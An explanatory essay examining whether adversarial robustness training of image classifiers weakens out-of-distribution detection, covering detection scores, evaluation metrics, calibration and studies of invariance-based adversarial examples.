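# Does robustness training suppress the signals that flag unfamiliar inputs?

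## Robustness training and how unfamiliar inputs are detected

Robustness training is any training that rewards a machine-learning model for keeping its output steady when its input changes in ways that should not matter. Engineers use it because noise too faint for a person to see can change an ordinary image classifier's answer. Out-of-distribution detection tries to flag inputs unlike anything in the model's training data, so that a person or a fallback system can take over. Most detection methods rely on the model responding differently to unfamiliar inputs. Robustness training makes models respond less to differences between inputs, so it could undermine detection.

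Suppose developers train a car's road-sign classifier on photographs of forty kinds of sign. To prepare it for winter and vandalism, they add copies of each photograph with snow or stickers pasted over the sign and keep the original label. The network learns to ignore white blotches and coloured patches when identifying a sign. Later, the car crosses a border and meets a sign outside the forty classes, a red-rimmed circle with a new symbol in it. The classifier must still spread its probability over the forty signs it has. Ideally, its confidence drops, or a monitor can detect an odd pattern inside the network. But the network might treat the new symbol like another sticker and output "speed limit" at 99% confidence. Robustness training could also make the new sign easier to detect, because a network that no longer depends on surface clutter may represent each of the forty signs more cleanly,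 and a forty-first could then stand out more.

### Two ways for an input to be unfamiliar

Snow on a known sign is covariate shift, in which familiar content appears in a new form. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, define this as a change in P(X), the distribution of inputs, while P(Y|X), the distribution of labels given an input, stays the same. Their example is a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, when the dogs in training sat on grass. The forty-first sign is semantic shift, which *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines as the appearance of classes absent from training. Tamang and colleagues define semantic shift more loosely as any change in P(Y|X), which would also cover a country changing the meaning of an old sign. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats covariate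 and semantic shift as independent axes, so an unknown sign under snow has shifted along both.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input differs from the training data in either way, while an in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same distribution. Researchers disagree on whether covariate shift should trigger an alarm. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) found that earlier work either left such inputs out of the tests or counted them as OOD. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, counts them as ID because a blurry dog is still a dog. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) describes another standard, failure detection, under which a shifted input counts as ID only if the model classifies it correctly. That seems closest to what the car needs, which is an alarm for a snowy stop sign only when the classifier misreads it. Under this standard,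 the set of inputs that deserve an alarm depends on the model, and robustness training ought to shrink it.

The choice matters for any test of robust models, because real detectors respond to both kinds of shift. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) reports that detectors tested on groups of ImageNet images with graded amounts of each shift worked best when the semantic shift was large and the covariate shift small. Suppose robustness training makes a classifier respond less to snow but doesn't change its behaviour on new signs. Detection will then appear to improve on a benchmark that counts snow as ID, because there are fewer false alarms, and to get worse on one that counts snow as OOD.

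### Training on the worst case

Adding snow to photographs is data augmentation, one form of robustness training. Another is consistency training, which teaches a language model to answer the same with and without some added text in the prompt. Researchers have studied adversarial training most, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its standard form:

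min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for a training image and y for its correct label. E is the average over the training distribution. The perturbation δ is an array of numbers added to the pixels, and the perturbation size ε is the largest δ allowed, as measured by some norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no pixel may change by more than ε. Under the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the summed squares of all the changes may not exceed ε. L is the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The inner maximization finds the permitted change that raises the loss most on each image, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to keep the average loss low under these changes.

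Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it by repeating one update:

x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign ∇L(θ, x′, y) )

The procedure starts at a random point within ε of the image. At each step, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, moves every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss, and then applies the projection Π, which brings any pixel changed by more than ε back within that limit. After a fixed number of steps, the model trains on the resulting image with the original label. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues set ε to 8 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255 and took seven steps of size 2. Seven steps could move a pixel 14 units, so the projection is needed to keep the change within 8. On handwritten digits, their network classified 99.2%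 of clean test images correctly after ordinary training, but 6.4% under a one-step attack. After adversarial training, it classified 89.3% correctly under the strongest attack they tried.

Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, class such attacks on a classifier as covariate shift, since the content of the picture stays the same. The formula makes the same assumption, because it holds y fixed while the image changes. The assumption fails for invariance-based adversarial examples, which change the true label but not the model's answer. It must also eventually fail as ε grows because, as Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker who can shift every pixel by more than half its range can turn any image uniformly grey.

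The formula averages only over training images and their neighbourhoods. It has no term for how the model handles a forty-first road sign, so any change in the alarm is a side effect. One result in the same paper illustrates the pressure towards stable answers. When Mądry and colleagues trained their smallest networks against PGD, the networks ended up giving every image the same class, which is perfectly stable under perturbation but useless for telling images apart.

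### Turning a model into an alarm

An OOD detector computes a score S(x) for how familiar an input x is and flags the input if the score falls below a threshold λ. The designer can set λ from familiar data alone, usually so that 95% of it passes.

The oldest of the standard scores is the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed as a baseline. It is simply the model's confidence in its top answer:

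S(x) = maxᵢ pᵢ(x), where pᵢ(x) = exp fᵢ(x) / Σⱼ exp fⱼ(x)

The logit fᵢ(x) is the raw score that the network's last layer gives class i before the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

Softmax discards some information. Add ten to every logit and the probabilities do not change. The energy score of Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keeps the overall level:

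S(x) = log Σᵢ exp fᵢ(x)

The energy-based score is the negative of what the paper calls the energy, so a higher score still means a more familiar input. In one of the paper's examples, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave a CIFAR-10 photograph a confidence of 1.0 and a picture of a house number a confidence of 0.99. Their energy-based scores were 11.19 and 7.11. Across six sets of unfamiliar images, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar ones, the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted fell from 51% with maximum softmax probability to 33% with the energy-based score.

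Other scores use features, the activations of the layer just before the logits, written h(x). Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure the Mahalanobis distance from an input's features to the nearest class:

S(x) = −minᵢ (h(x) − μᵢ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h(x) − μᵢ)

Here μᵢ is the average feature vector of the training images in class i, and C is the covariance of the features around those averages, pooled over the classes. Dividing by C gives more weight to displacements in directions where familiar images vary little. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, again with 95% of familiar images passing, this distance flagged 55% of house-number pictures, compared with 32% for maximum softmax probability. Lee and colleagues then added a small perturbation to every input before scoring it, chosen to raise its score, and the share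 flagged rose to 92%. This step works only if familiar and unfamiliar inputs respond differently to tiny changes, so one might expect robustness training to interfere with it.

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, dropped the assumption that each class forms a Gaussian cloud in feature space, having tested it on their networks and rejected it. They scale features to unit length, z(x) = h(x)/‖h(x)‖, and take the distance to the k-th closest training image:

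S(x) = −‖z(x) − zₖ‖

On a CIFAR-10 classifier, a nearest-neighbour score with k = 50 missed 29% of unfamiliar images on average, while a Mahalanobis score on the same network missed 38%. Results varied widely between image sets, so a result for one detector on one set is weak evidence about other detectors or sets. The Mahalanobis score missed only 9% of house numbers, compared with 28% for the nearest-neighbour score, but it missed 84% of scene photographs, compared with 48%.

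### Measuring the alarm

Suppose the road-sign classifier processes five signs from its forty classes and five from outside them, with these maximum softmax probabilities:

| Familiar signs (ID) | Unfamiliar signs (OOD) |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.97 | 0.66 |
| 0.94 | 0.60 |
| 0.88 | 0.52 |
| 0.70 | 0.45 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen familiar input scores as more familiar than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. The five familiar and five unfamiliar signs form 25 pairs. The familiar sign at 0.99 scores higher than all five unfamiliar signs, and each of the other four scores higher than every unfamiliar sign except the one at 0.98. The familiar sign therefore scores higher in 5 + 4 × 4 = 21 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 21/25, or 84%, compared with 50% for guessing.

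FPR95 is the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. With familiar inputs as the positive class, it is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass when the threshold lets 95% of familiar inputs through. With only five familiar signs, all five must pass, so the threshold is 0.70. One in five unfamiliar signs also passes at that threshold, so FPR95 is 20%.

Some researchers treat the unfamiliar inputs as positive, which changes what FPR95 measures. The threshold must then catch 95% of unfamiliar signs, here all five, so the detector has to flag everything scoring 0.98 or less. That causes false alarms on four of the five familiar signs, for an FPR95 of 80%. The scores are the same under both definitions, and the gap between the two results comes from one unfamiliar sign that the model overconfidently scored at 0.98.

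Liu, Lee and Sun and their colleagues all treat ID as the positive class, as does *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, and Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as positive. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) criticizes papers for citing one another while switching between the two conventions without explanation. In work on detection scores, the false-positive rate more commonly means the share of OOD inputs that pass unflagged when 95% of ID inputs pass. AUROC avoids the problem because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel note, it stays the same if the classes are swapped and the sign of the scores is reversed.

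### Calibration, detection and where the signal sits

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy: of all the answers it gives at 80% confidence, about 80% are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts n test inputs into bins by confidence and averages the gap in each bin:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of inputs in bin m.

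Calibration can improve while detection stays the same, as the toy example shows. If the classifier gets four of the five familiar signs right, its accuracy on them is 80%. Its average confidence on them is 89.6%, so the ECE with a single bin is 9.6 points. Subtracting 0.096 from all ten scores reduces the ECE to zero but leaves the order of the signs unchanged, so AUROC is still 84% and FPR95 is still 20%. Detection depends on how the familiar and unfamiliar groups rank against each other, whereas researchers normally compute ECE on the familiar group alone.

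Trained networks show the same separation between calibration and detection. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a digit classifier, which classified it with an average confidence of 91% even though it contained no digits. Real digits tended to score higher still, and the AUROC was 90%. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) compared image classifiers that share one architecture. A model adversarially trained with an ℓ2 perturbation size of 0.5 had an ECE of 1.58%, against 3.50% for a control with ε set to zero, but its detection AUROC was slightly lower, at 87.5% against 88.9%. That drop is small compared with the spread of about ten points around each average, so it is weak evidence that robustness training harms detection. The comparison does show that calibration can improve without detection improving.

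It also matters whether a monitor uses the model's output or its internal activations. Expressed uncertainty is doubt that shows in the output. For a classifier, this means the class probabilities; for a language model, it also includes stated confidence, hedging and declining to answer. An internal signal is information in the activations that a separate reader could use to tell that an input is unusual or risky. Maximum softmax probability is the simplest measure of expressed uncertainty, while the two feature distances use internal signals. Energy falls in between because it is computed from the output layer but keeps information that is lost in the conversion to probabilities.

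Lee and colleagues argue that activations are a better place than outputs to look for signs of unfamiliar input. They call the output space "label-overfitted" because training shapes it to separate the known classes, so an input far from all of them can still land well inside one class's region. Results from Krumpl and colleagues are at least partly consistent with this. Across 56 models, maximum softmax probability separated OOD images from correctly classified familiar ones with an AUROC of 91%, but this fell to 68% when the familiar images were misclassified, so the score reflected difficulty as much as unfamiliarity. GRAM, a detector that uses statistics of activations from shallow to deep layers, scored 90% in both cases. However, an internal signal is useful only once someone builds a detector for it, and a detector fitted to one network may not work on the same network after further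 training.

One view is that robustness training suppresses the signals that flag unfamiliar inputs, because a model that learns to ignore differences between inputs will also ignore those that mark a new kind of input. Another is that it improves these signals, because a model that depends less on surface detail is less likely to be confident about unfamiliar inputs. A third is that the signals disappear from the model's output but remain in its activations, where a separate detector could find them.

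## The case that robustness makes models blind to real change

Adversarial training rewards a model for keeping the original label on every image within ε of a training image, even when the correct label has changed. For example, a small sticker can turn the "30" on a speed-limit sign into "80". If that change fits within ε, training teaches the classifier to keep predicting "30". A model trained to ignore such a change might also fail to detect that a sign belongs to none of its forty classes.

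### Different images with identical outputs

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, gave this kind of blindness its first definition. Let o(x) be the label that an ideal judge, in practice a person, gives to image x. Let G(x) be some output of the network, which can be a hidden layer, the logits or the final answer. An image x* is an invariance-based adversarial example for x if

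G(x*) = G(x) but o(x*) ≠ o(x)

Conversely, in a sensitivity-based adversarial example, the network's answer changes while the person's label stays the same. The 2018 definition does not limit how far x* may be from x.

Most networks discard information at many layers, which makes it hard to work out which images share an output. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore built a network F that discards nothing until its last step. It turns an image made of d numbers into a list of d other numbers, and anyone can run it backwards to recover the image exactly. The first C entries of the list, z_s, serve as the logits for C classes. The classifier ignores the remaining entries, z_n. To make an invariance-based example, the researchers took z_s from one image and z_n from another, and ran the network backwards:

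x* = F⁻¹(z_s of the first image, z_n of the second image)

The new image has exactly the logits of the first image by construction, but it looks like the second. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the method could combine almost any image content with any set of logits. The network got 29.5% of validation images wrong, about the same as standard classifiers of the time, so a weak model doesn't explain the result. A search for images with logits close to a target found the same failure in an ordinary ResNet-152, which can't be run backwards.

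A monitor that uses only the logits, such as maximum softmax probability or the energy score, gives the two images the same score, so no threshold can separate them. A detector that also used z_n could still distinguish them.

However, these networks had ordinary training. Jacobsen and colleagues blame cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. Because F loses no information, everything the image reveals about its label y splits into two parts:

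I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s)

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one quantity from another. Training increases the first term on the right, the label information in the logits. Once the logits contain enough information to classify the training images, the loss doesn't reward the model for using the label information left in z_n. Excess invariance therefore exists even without robustness training, so critics of robustness training have to show that it increases this invariance.

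### Why the size limit creates a trade-off

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues argued in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that robustness makes models miss real changes in their inputs. Their extreme case is a classifier that misses every change of content because it gives every image the same answer, like the smallest networks of Mądry and colleagues.

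A more realistic case is a digit classifier that first turns every pixel brighter than 0.5 white and every other pixel black. This step removes most small changes in brightness, which makes the classifier very robust under the ℓ∞ norm. It also removes faint strokes, even ones a person can see. The paper shows a one and a four that become the same image after thresholding.

Sensitivity and invariance don't have to trade off. For a linear classifier with matrix A, the largest singular value (the most that A stretches any change) determines sensitivity, while the smallest singular value and the directions that A ignores completely determine invariance. The two can vary independently. A single flaw can also make a classifier too sensitive to some changes and too invariant to others. Jacobsen and colleagues considered a classifier that must distinguish points on a sphere of radius 1 from points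 on a sphere of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions, but doesn't use ten of those dimensions. If a point on the outer sphere moves enough of its length into the ten unused dimensions, the classifier will place it on the inner sphere. A point on the inner sphere can gain length in those dimensions until it lies on the outer sphere, without changing the classifier's answer. Using all 500 dimensions would fix both problems.

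Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, traced the trade-off to the norm that measures the size of a change. Their ideal judge, the oracle O, gives each image a class, or the symbol ⊥ if people cannot label it. For an image x with label y, the smallest class-changing perturbation has size

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) ∉ {y, ⊥} }

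They call a distance aligned with the oracle if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of a different class. Pixel norms do not meet this definition. In one of their illustrations, a change of ℓ2 size 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible. They expect pixel norms to fail in this way on any dataset that contains small objects, since covering a small object changes few pixels.

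Suppose the norm is misaligned at an image x, so that an image u of a different class lies at distance ε* from x and an image v of the same class as x lies further away. If developers train with ε below ε*, the training does not cover v, so the model may misclassify v even though its content has not changed. Covering v requires raising ε above ε*, but the permitted region then also contains u, and a model that meets the training objective must misclassify u. No choice of ε rules out both errors, although a model trained with ε below ε* might still classify v correctly.

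A perfectly aligned distance could remove the conflict, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Someone with an aligned distance could keep one labelled example of each class and give every new image the label of the nearest example. By the definition of alignment, the nearest example is always from the correct class, so every label would be right. Conversely, someone with a perfect classifier could build an aligned distance by setting it to 0 between images of the same class and 1 between images of different classes.

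The lemma is correct, but its definition of an aligned distance is very strict. Every photograph of a dog must be closer to every other photograph of a dog than to any photograph of a cat. An engineer who wants a road-sign classifier to withstand snow needs much less, and a distance that matched human judgement better than pixel norms do, even imperfectly, would reduce the conflict.

*Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) similarly argues that a vision system aligned with people should not be robust to all small perturbations. A line drawing laid over a photograph is a small perturbation by the usual measures, yet people see meaning in it.

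### How an overly robust model can pass its tests

A model that misses changes of class might be expected to do badly on ordinary test images. Tramèr and colleagues use a small mathematical model to show why it need not. A hidden variable z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has d + 2 features:

x₁ = z/2

x₂ = z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, and −z otherwise

x₃, …, x_{d+2} ~ N(z/√d, k), each drawn independently

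The true label is the sign of x₁. The larger the constant k, the less the other features reveal about z. In the real world k is large, say 100, so x₂ matches z only 50.5% of the time and is nearly useless. People who assemble datasets remove odd cases, so the model sets k to 1 + α for a dataset, where α is small. If α is 0.1, x₂ matches z about 95.5% of the time. A small fraction δ of the dataset's labels are wrong.

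The most accurate classifier on this dataset matches the true label at least 1 − δ of the time, but it has the usual sensitivity-based failure. It gives some weight to each of the d weak features, so shifting all of them by an amount on the order of 1/√d, which is tiny when d is large, is enough to reverse its answer.

Suppose developers train against ℓ∞ perturbations of size 0.99. An attacker can move x₁ from 0.5 to −0.49, so neither x₁ nor the weak features are useful under attack. But the same attack can only reduce x₂ from 1 to 0.01, which is still positive. A classifier that uses only the sign of x₂ therefore keeps an accuracy of about 95% under attack, apart from the label noise, and would pass a standard robustness test. Yet any change that pushes x₁ past zero reverses the true label, and the classifier does not respond. Under the worst such change, it agrees with the oracle 0% of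 the time. The smallest class-changing perturbation here is about 0.5, and training at nearly twice that size has made the classifier drop the one feature that defines the class.

Tramèr and colleagues call x₂ an overly robust feature and give an example from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The number of bright pixels in an image predicts the digit 8 fairly well within MNIST, even under ℓ∞ noise of size 0.4, but presumably predicts it poorly among digits in general. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so the collection may contain no images that would show the pixel count to be unreliable.

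Overly robust features are a danger for a monitor because an unfamiliar input can happen to have one. If a red rim predicts one of the forty sign classes in the training photographs, and training at a large ε has made the classifier rely on it, then the classifier will confidently label any foreign sign with a red rim, whatever symbol is inside it.

### The study of handwritten digits

To test the argument, Tramèr and colleagues made invariance-based examples from MNIST digits and asked people to label them. Under the ℓ0 norm, which counts changed pixels, their program took a digit, such as an 8, then rotated, shifted, sheared and resized images from the other classes to find the closest match, such as a 3. It grouped the pixels that differed strongly between the two images into clusters, tried changing only some of the clusters, and used a generative model to pick the result that looked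 most like a real digit. Successful examples changed an average of about 26 of the 784 pixels. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the program moved each digit towards its target image as far as the limit allowed, 0.3 or 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

The program produced 100 examples for each norm. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in a pixel editor. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. An example counted as successful if at least 70% of the raters agreed on a label different from the original. Of the ℓ0 examples, 55% succeeded, as did 21% of the generated ℓ∞ examples at size 0.3 and 37% at size 0.4. Of the handmade examples at size 0.4, 88% succeeded.

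The researchers then ran several classifiers on the examples that had changed people's labels, and counted how often each classifier gave the new human label:

| Classifier | ℓ0 examples | ℓ∞ examples, size 0.3 | ℓ∞ examples, size 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Defence designed for ℓ0 changes | 38% | 19% | 27% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
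| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ size 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 size 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |

ABS is a robust digit classifier, and Binary ABS is a version of it for black-and-white images. On the ℓ0 examples, the ordinary network agreed with people 80% of the time, while the robust models agreed 27% to 58% of the time. The ordinary network did much worse on the ℓ∞ examples but still beat every robust model. Scores are lower at size 0.3 than at 0.4 because images that change people's minds with a smaller alteration are harder for a model to label as people do. Only 21 of the 100 generated examples at size 0.3 met the 70% standard, so I would not read much into differences of a few points in that column.

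The models in the table differ in design as well as training, so a second experiment gives better evidence about robustness training itself. Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks with the same architecture, raising ε from 0 to 0.4. Agreement with people on the ℓ∞ examples fell as ε rose. A network trained at 0.2 did worse than an ordinary one even on examples of size 0.3 and above, beyond the size used in its training. Protection against sensitivity-based attacks, however, fell sharply beyond the trained size. A network trained at 0.3 classified 92% of digits correctly under attacks of that size, but only 7% under attacks of size 0.4.

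One model's designers had proved that, for 87% of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could move it from the correct answer. Its answers matched people's labels on 63% of the 100 generated examples of that size and 12% of the 50 handmade ones. People had changed their labels on 37% of the generated examples and 88% of the handmade ones, so a model that followed almost none of the changes would be expected to get these scores. The proof is valid, but for many of these images it guarantees an answer that people now consider wrong.

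Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, found the same trade-off in their own network. After adversarial training with perturbations of size 0.3, the network's accuracy under sensitivity-based attack rose from 0% to 88.9%, but its agreement with people on the handmade digits fell from 80.0% to 57.9%.

They also dispute the labels that the 2020 program assigns to its own images. When ten people labelled 500 generated images, the program's labels proved unreliable. Retraining an ordinary network on the program's labels cut its accuracy on untouched digits from 99.9% to 7.9%, while retraining on human labels cut it only to 95.0%. This objection doesn't affect the main results of the 2020 study, because Tramèr and colleagues scored every classifier against human labels. But developers who want to train on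 such examples would need people to label them first, which adds to the cost.

Both groups tried to reduce the trade-off. Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts to adversarial training, to discourage shortcuts such as counting bright pixels. These networks agreed with people more often, but those trained at large ε still did worse than an ordinary network. Rauter and colleagues trained on sensitivity-based and invariance-based adversarial examples together, and reached 79% on the first kind of attack and 71% on the second. Earlier in the same run, the scores were 87% and 76%, close to the best that either kind of training achieved alone. But results fluctuated a lot during training, so picking the best point afterward overstates how well the method works. The experiment also used only one small network and 500 invariance-based examples.

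### Whether the argument reaches photographs

Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which anyone could train models to withstand large perturbations. They expected the same trade-off on photographs once training improved. Whether the trade-off matters today depends on how the perturbation sizes now in use compare with ε*.

On ImageNet, the perturbations commonly used in training seem to be well below the size needed to change the category people see. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used adversarially trained networks to design changes to photographs. They showed people each altered photograph for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine animal categories. With changes of ℓ2 size 30, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. Changes of the same size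 designed with an ordinary network had little effect on people. Since a common training limit is 3, the typical class-changing perturbation could be up to ten times larger than the largest the network trains on. Few training images should therefore have a neighbour of another class within that limit.

CIFAR-10 leaves less room between the standard training size and ε*. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked a highly robust classifier at the standard ℓ∞ size of 8/255, and it misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to label those attacked images, and the team concluded that 727 no longer fitted their original label. In 39% of the 727, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the classifier. So ε* seems to be no larger than the standard training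 size for roughly 280 test images.

In these cases the classifier changed its answer along with the people, so they are not invariance-based failures. The classifier was arguably right, but the benchmark counted its answer as wrong. Adversarial training scores answers the same way, and Bartoldson and colleagues report preliminary evidence that attacks during training also produce such images. When they do, training penalizes the network for responding to a real change. The exact share is uncertain because there were only three human raters, all from the research team.

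The conflict should grow as developers raise the perturbation bound, ε, unless they change the training objective. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and Sriramanan (2022) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers at ε = 16/255 with a method meant to keep the network's predictions in line with a human judge's, instead of requiring the original label for every perturbed image. They report better results than earlier defences at both 16/255 and 8/255. A large ε may do less harm than the simple argument implies if the training labels change when the image's content does.

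Direct comparisons of robust and ordinary networks on ImageNet give mixed results. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, started from a photograph of one class, such as a goose, and moved it step by step towards a photograph of another, such as a terrier. From each step they removed the part that would change the network's confidence in "goose", and added a small correction to keep that confidence high. The final image looked like a terrier, but the network still classified it as a goose. The method worked on both an ordinary ResNet-50 and one adversarially trained at 4/255. The ordinary network's final images were closer to the real terrier, so judged on single images, it was blinder to the change than the robust one.

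Across wider regions, the order reversed. The researchers blended each source photograph with pairs of these deceptive images and measured the network's average confidence in the source class. The average was 0.56 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.83 for the adversarially trained one, even though the ordinary network was more confident about the source photographs themselves. On DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, adversarial training instead lowered the average from 0.68 to 0.59. How far the blindness extends may therefore depend on the architecture.

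Another test is whether people share a network's invariances. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, searched for images that differed as much as possible from a reference image while barely changing the network's output for its class. They asked 25 people to sort the images into twelve categories. If people still recognize the class, the network is right to ignore the difference. People recognized more of the images made with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than of those made with an ordinary one. The gap narrowed when the search maximized differences in the network's deep layers instead of in the pixels. Still, this is good evidence that robustness training at the usual perturbation sizes removes some bad invariances, which one would not expect from the MNIST argument.

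*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) suggests that many bad invariances are specific to individual networks. People could not recognize images built to match the late layers of a single network, but images built to match several networks at once could look natural.

Large vision models are blind to some real changes even without robustness training. *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (2024) reports images with very different content but almost identical embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent them. In *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) started from a white canvas, changed one colour value of one pixel at a time, and kept each change that brought the embedding closer to a chosen target. After 50,000 attempts per target on CLIP, a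 model that matches images with text, they had altered about 0.3% of the values. The nearly blank canvases matched ImageNet captions better than real photographs did, with an average similarity of 0.33 against 0.27. In 94% of cases, the intended caption ranked first among 1,000. The attack also succeeded 86% of the time on DINOv3, a model trained on images alone.

This is not evidence against robustness training. The canvas is an invariance failure when compared with a real photograph, because it still matches even though the content is gone. It is also a sensitivity failure when compared with the white canvas it started from, because a few hundred tiny edits moved the embedding a long way. Jacobsen and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that, without a size limit, the same image can be either kind of adversarial example, depending on the starting image. Robustness training targets sensitivity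 failures, so it could plausibly make such canvases harder to build.

### From a wrong answer to a silent alarm

Even on MNIST, the experiments don't directly test whether a model flags unfamiliar inputs. When a 3 becomes a 5, the model should answer "5", since both digits are familiar. The 2020 definition also requires that people can label the altered image, which excludes scribbles, foreign letters and nearly blank canvases, the inputs an OOD detector most needs to flag.

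The argument extends fairly naturally to changes that make an image unlabelable. If ε* also covered these, it could only get smaller, because more kinds of change would count. Smudging a digit until nobody can read it probably takes a smaller change than turning it into a different digit. Training with changes larger than that rewards the model for answering confidently on an unreadable image. The CIFAR-10 study found possible examples at the standard training size, where 61% of its 727 invalid images were ambiguous, with no clearly visible object of the labelled class.

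A real forty-first sign is a harder case for the argument because it is not a slightly altered copy of a familiar sign. The argument applies to it only if robustness training also makes models miss changes larger than those used in training. This happened on MNIST and with ResNet-50, but not clearly with DeiT-S.

A network can also keep its answer while becoming less confident in it. Tramèr and colleagues recorded only each classifier's top answer, as did Rauter and colleagues. Their studies would count a network as failing if it still answered "3" but its confidence fell from 99% to 55%, even though a monitor based on maximum softmax probability might detect the drop. Balasubramanian and colleagues did measure confidence, but on images they had built to keep it high.

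The internal signal could also survive. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which pairs of images with different labels but nearly the same logits were hard to find for robust networks. Jacobsen and colleagues found the opposite in ordinary networks. Tramèr and colleagues accept that their argument implies nothing about a model's feature layers. A classifier could therefore wrongly give a 3 and an altered 3 the same label while its features still differ enough for a separate detector to detect the change.

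## The case that robustness makes confidence more trustworthy

An alarm based on confidence fails when a model is confident in its wrong answers. Ordinary image classifiers often make such confident errors, and adversarial training penalizes them. The loss on an image is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives the correct label. Suppose a sign lies so close to the boundary between "30" and "80" that some permitted perturbation will push it to the wrong side. If the classifier then gives the correct label a probability of 1%, the loss is 4.6, compared with 0.9 at a probability of 40%. Training on the worst perturbation of every image therefore favors lower confidence wherever the classifier can't reliably keep the correct answer. This may also make the classifier less likely to give any label a probability of 99% when it sees an unfamiliar sign.

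The broadest recent comparison gives this argument little support. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) measured 326 ImageNet classifiers on nine qualities, including calibration. Compared with ordinary versions of the same networks, adversarially trained models kept more of their accuracy on sketches and other restyled images, but they were less accurate on normal photographs and tended to have higher calibration error. The researchers call the higher calibration error a trend and leave it out of their conclusions about adversarial training, so it is weak evidence of harm. An earlier study found evidence that adversarially trained ResNets are better calibrated, so the answer may depend on which models are compared.

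### Seventy-one pairs of classifiers

That earlier study is the main evidence for the optimistic view. Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, collected 71 robust models from a public leaderboard and compared them with ordinary models of the same architectures. The datasets were CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. They tested the models on clean images, on images attacked with PGD, and on images attacked with Squares, a method that makes random changes until the answer flips and doesn't need the model's gradients. They separated two kinds of error:

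overconfidence = average confidence when the answer is wrong

underconfidence = average of (1 − confidence) when the answer is right

Robust models were less overconfident than ordinary ones on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, their average ECE was also much lower:

| Test images | Ordinary models | Robust models |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| Attacked with PGD | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Attacked with Squares | 0.66 | 0.21 |

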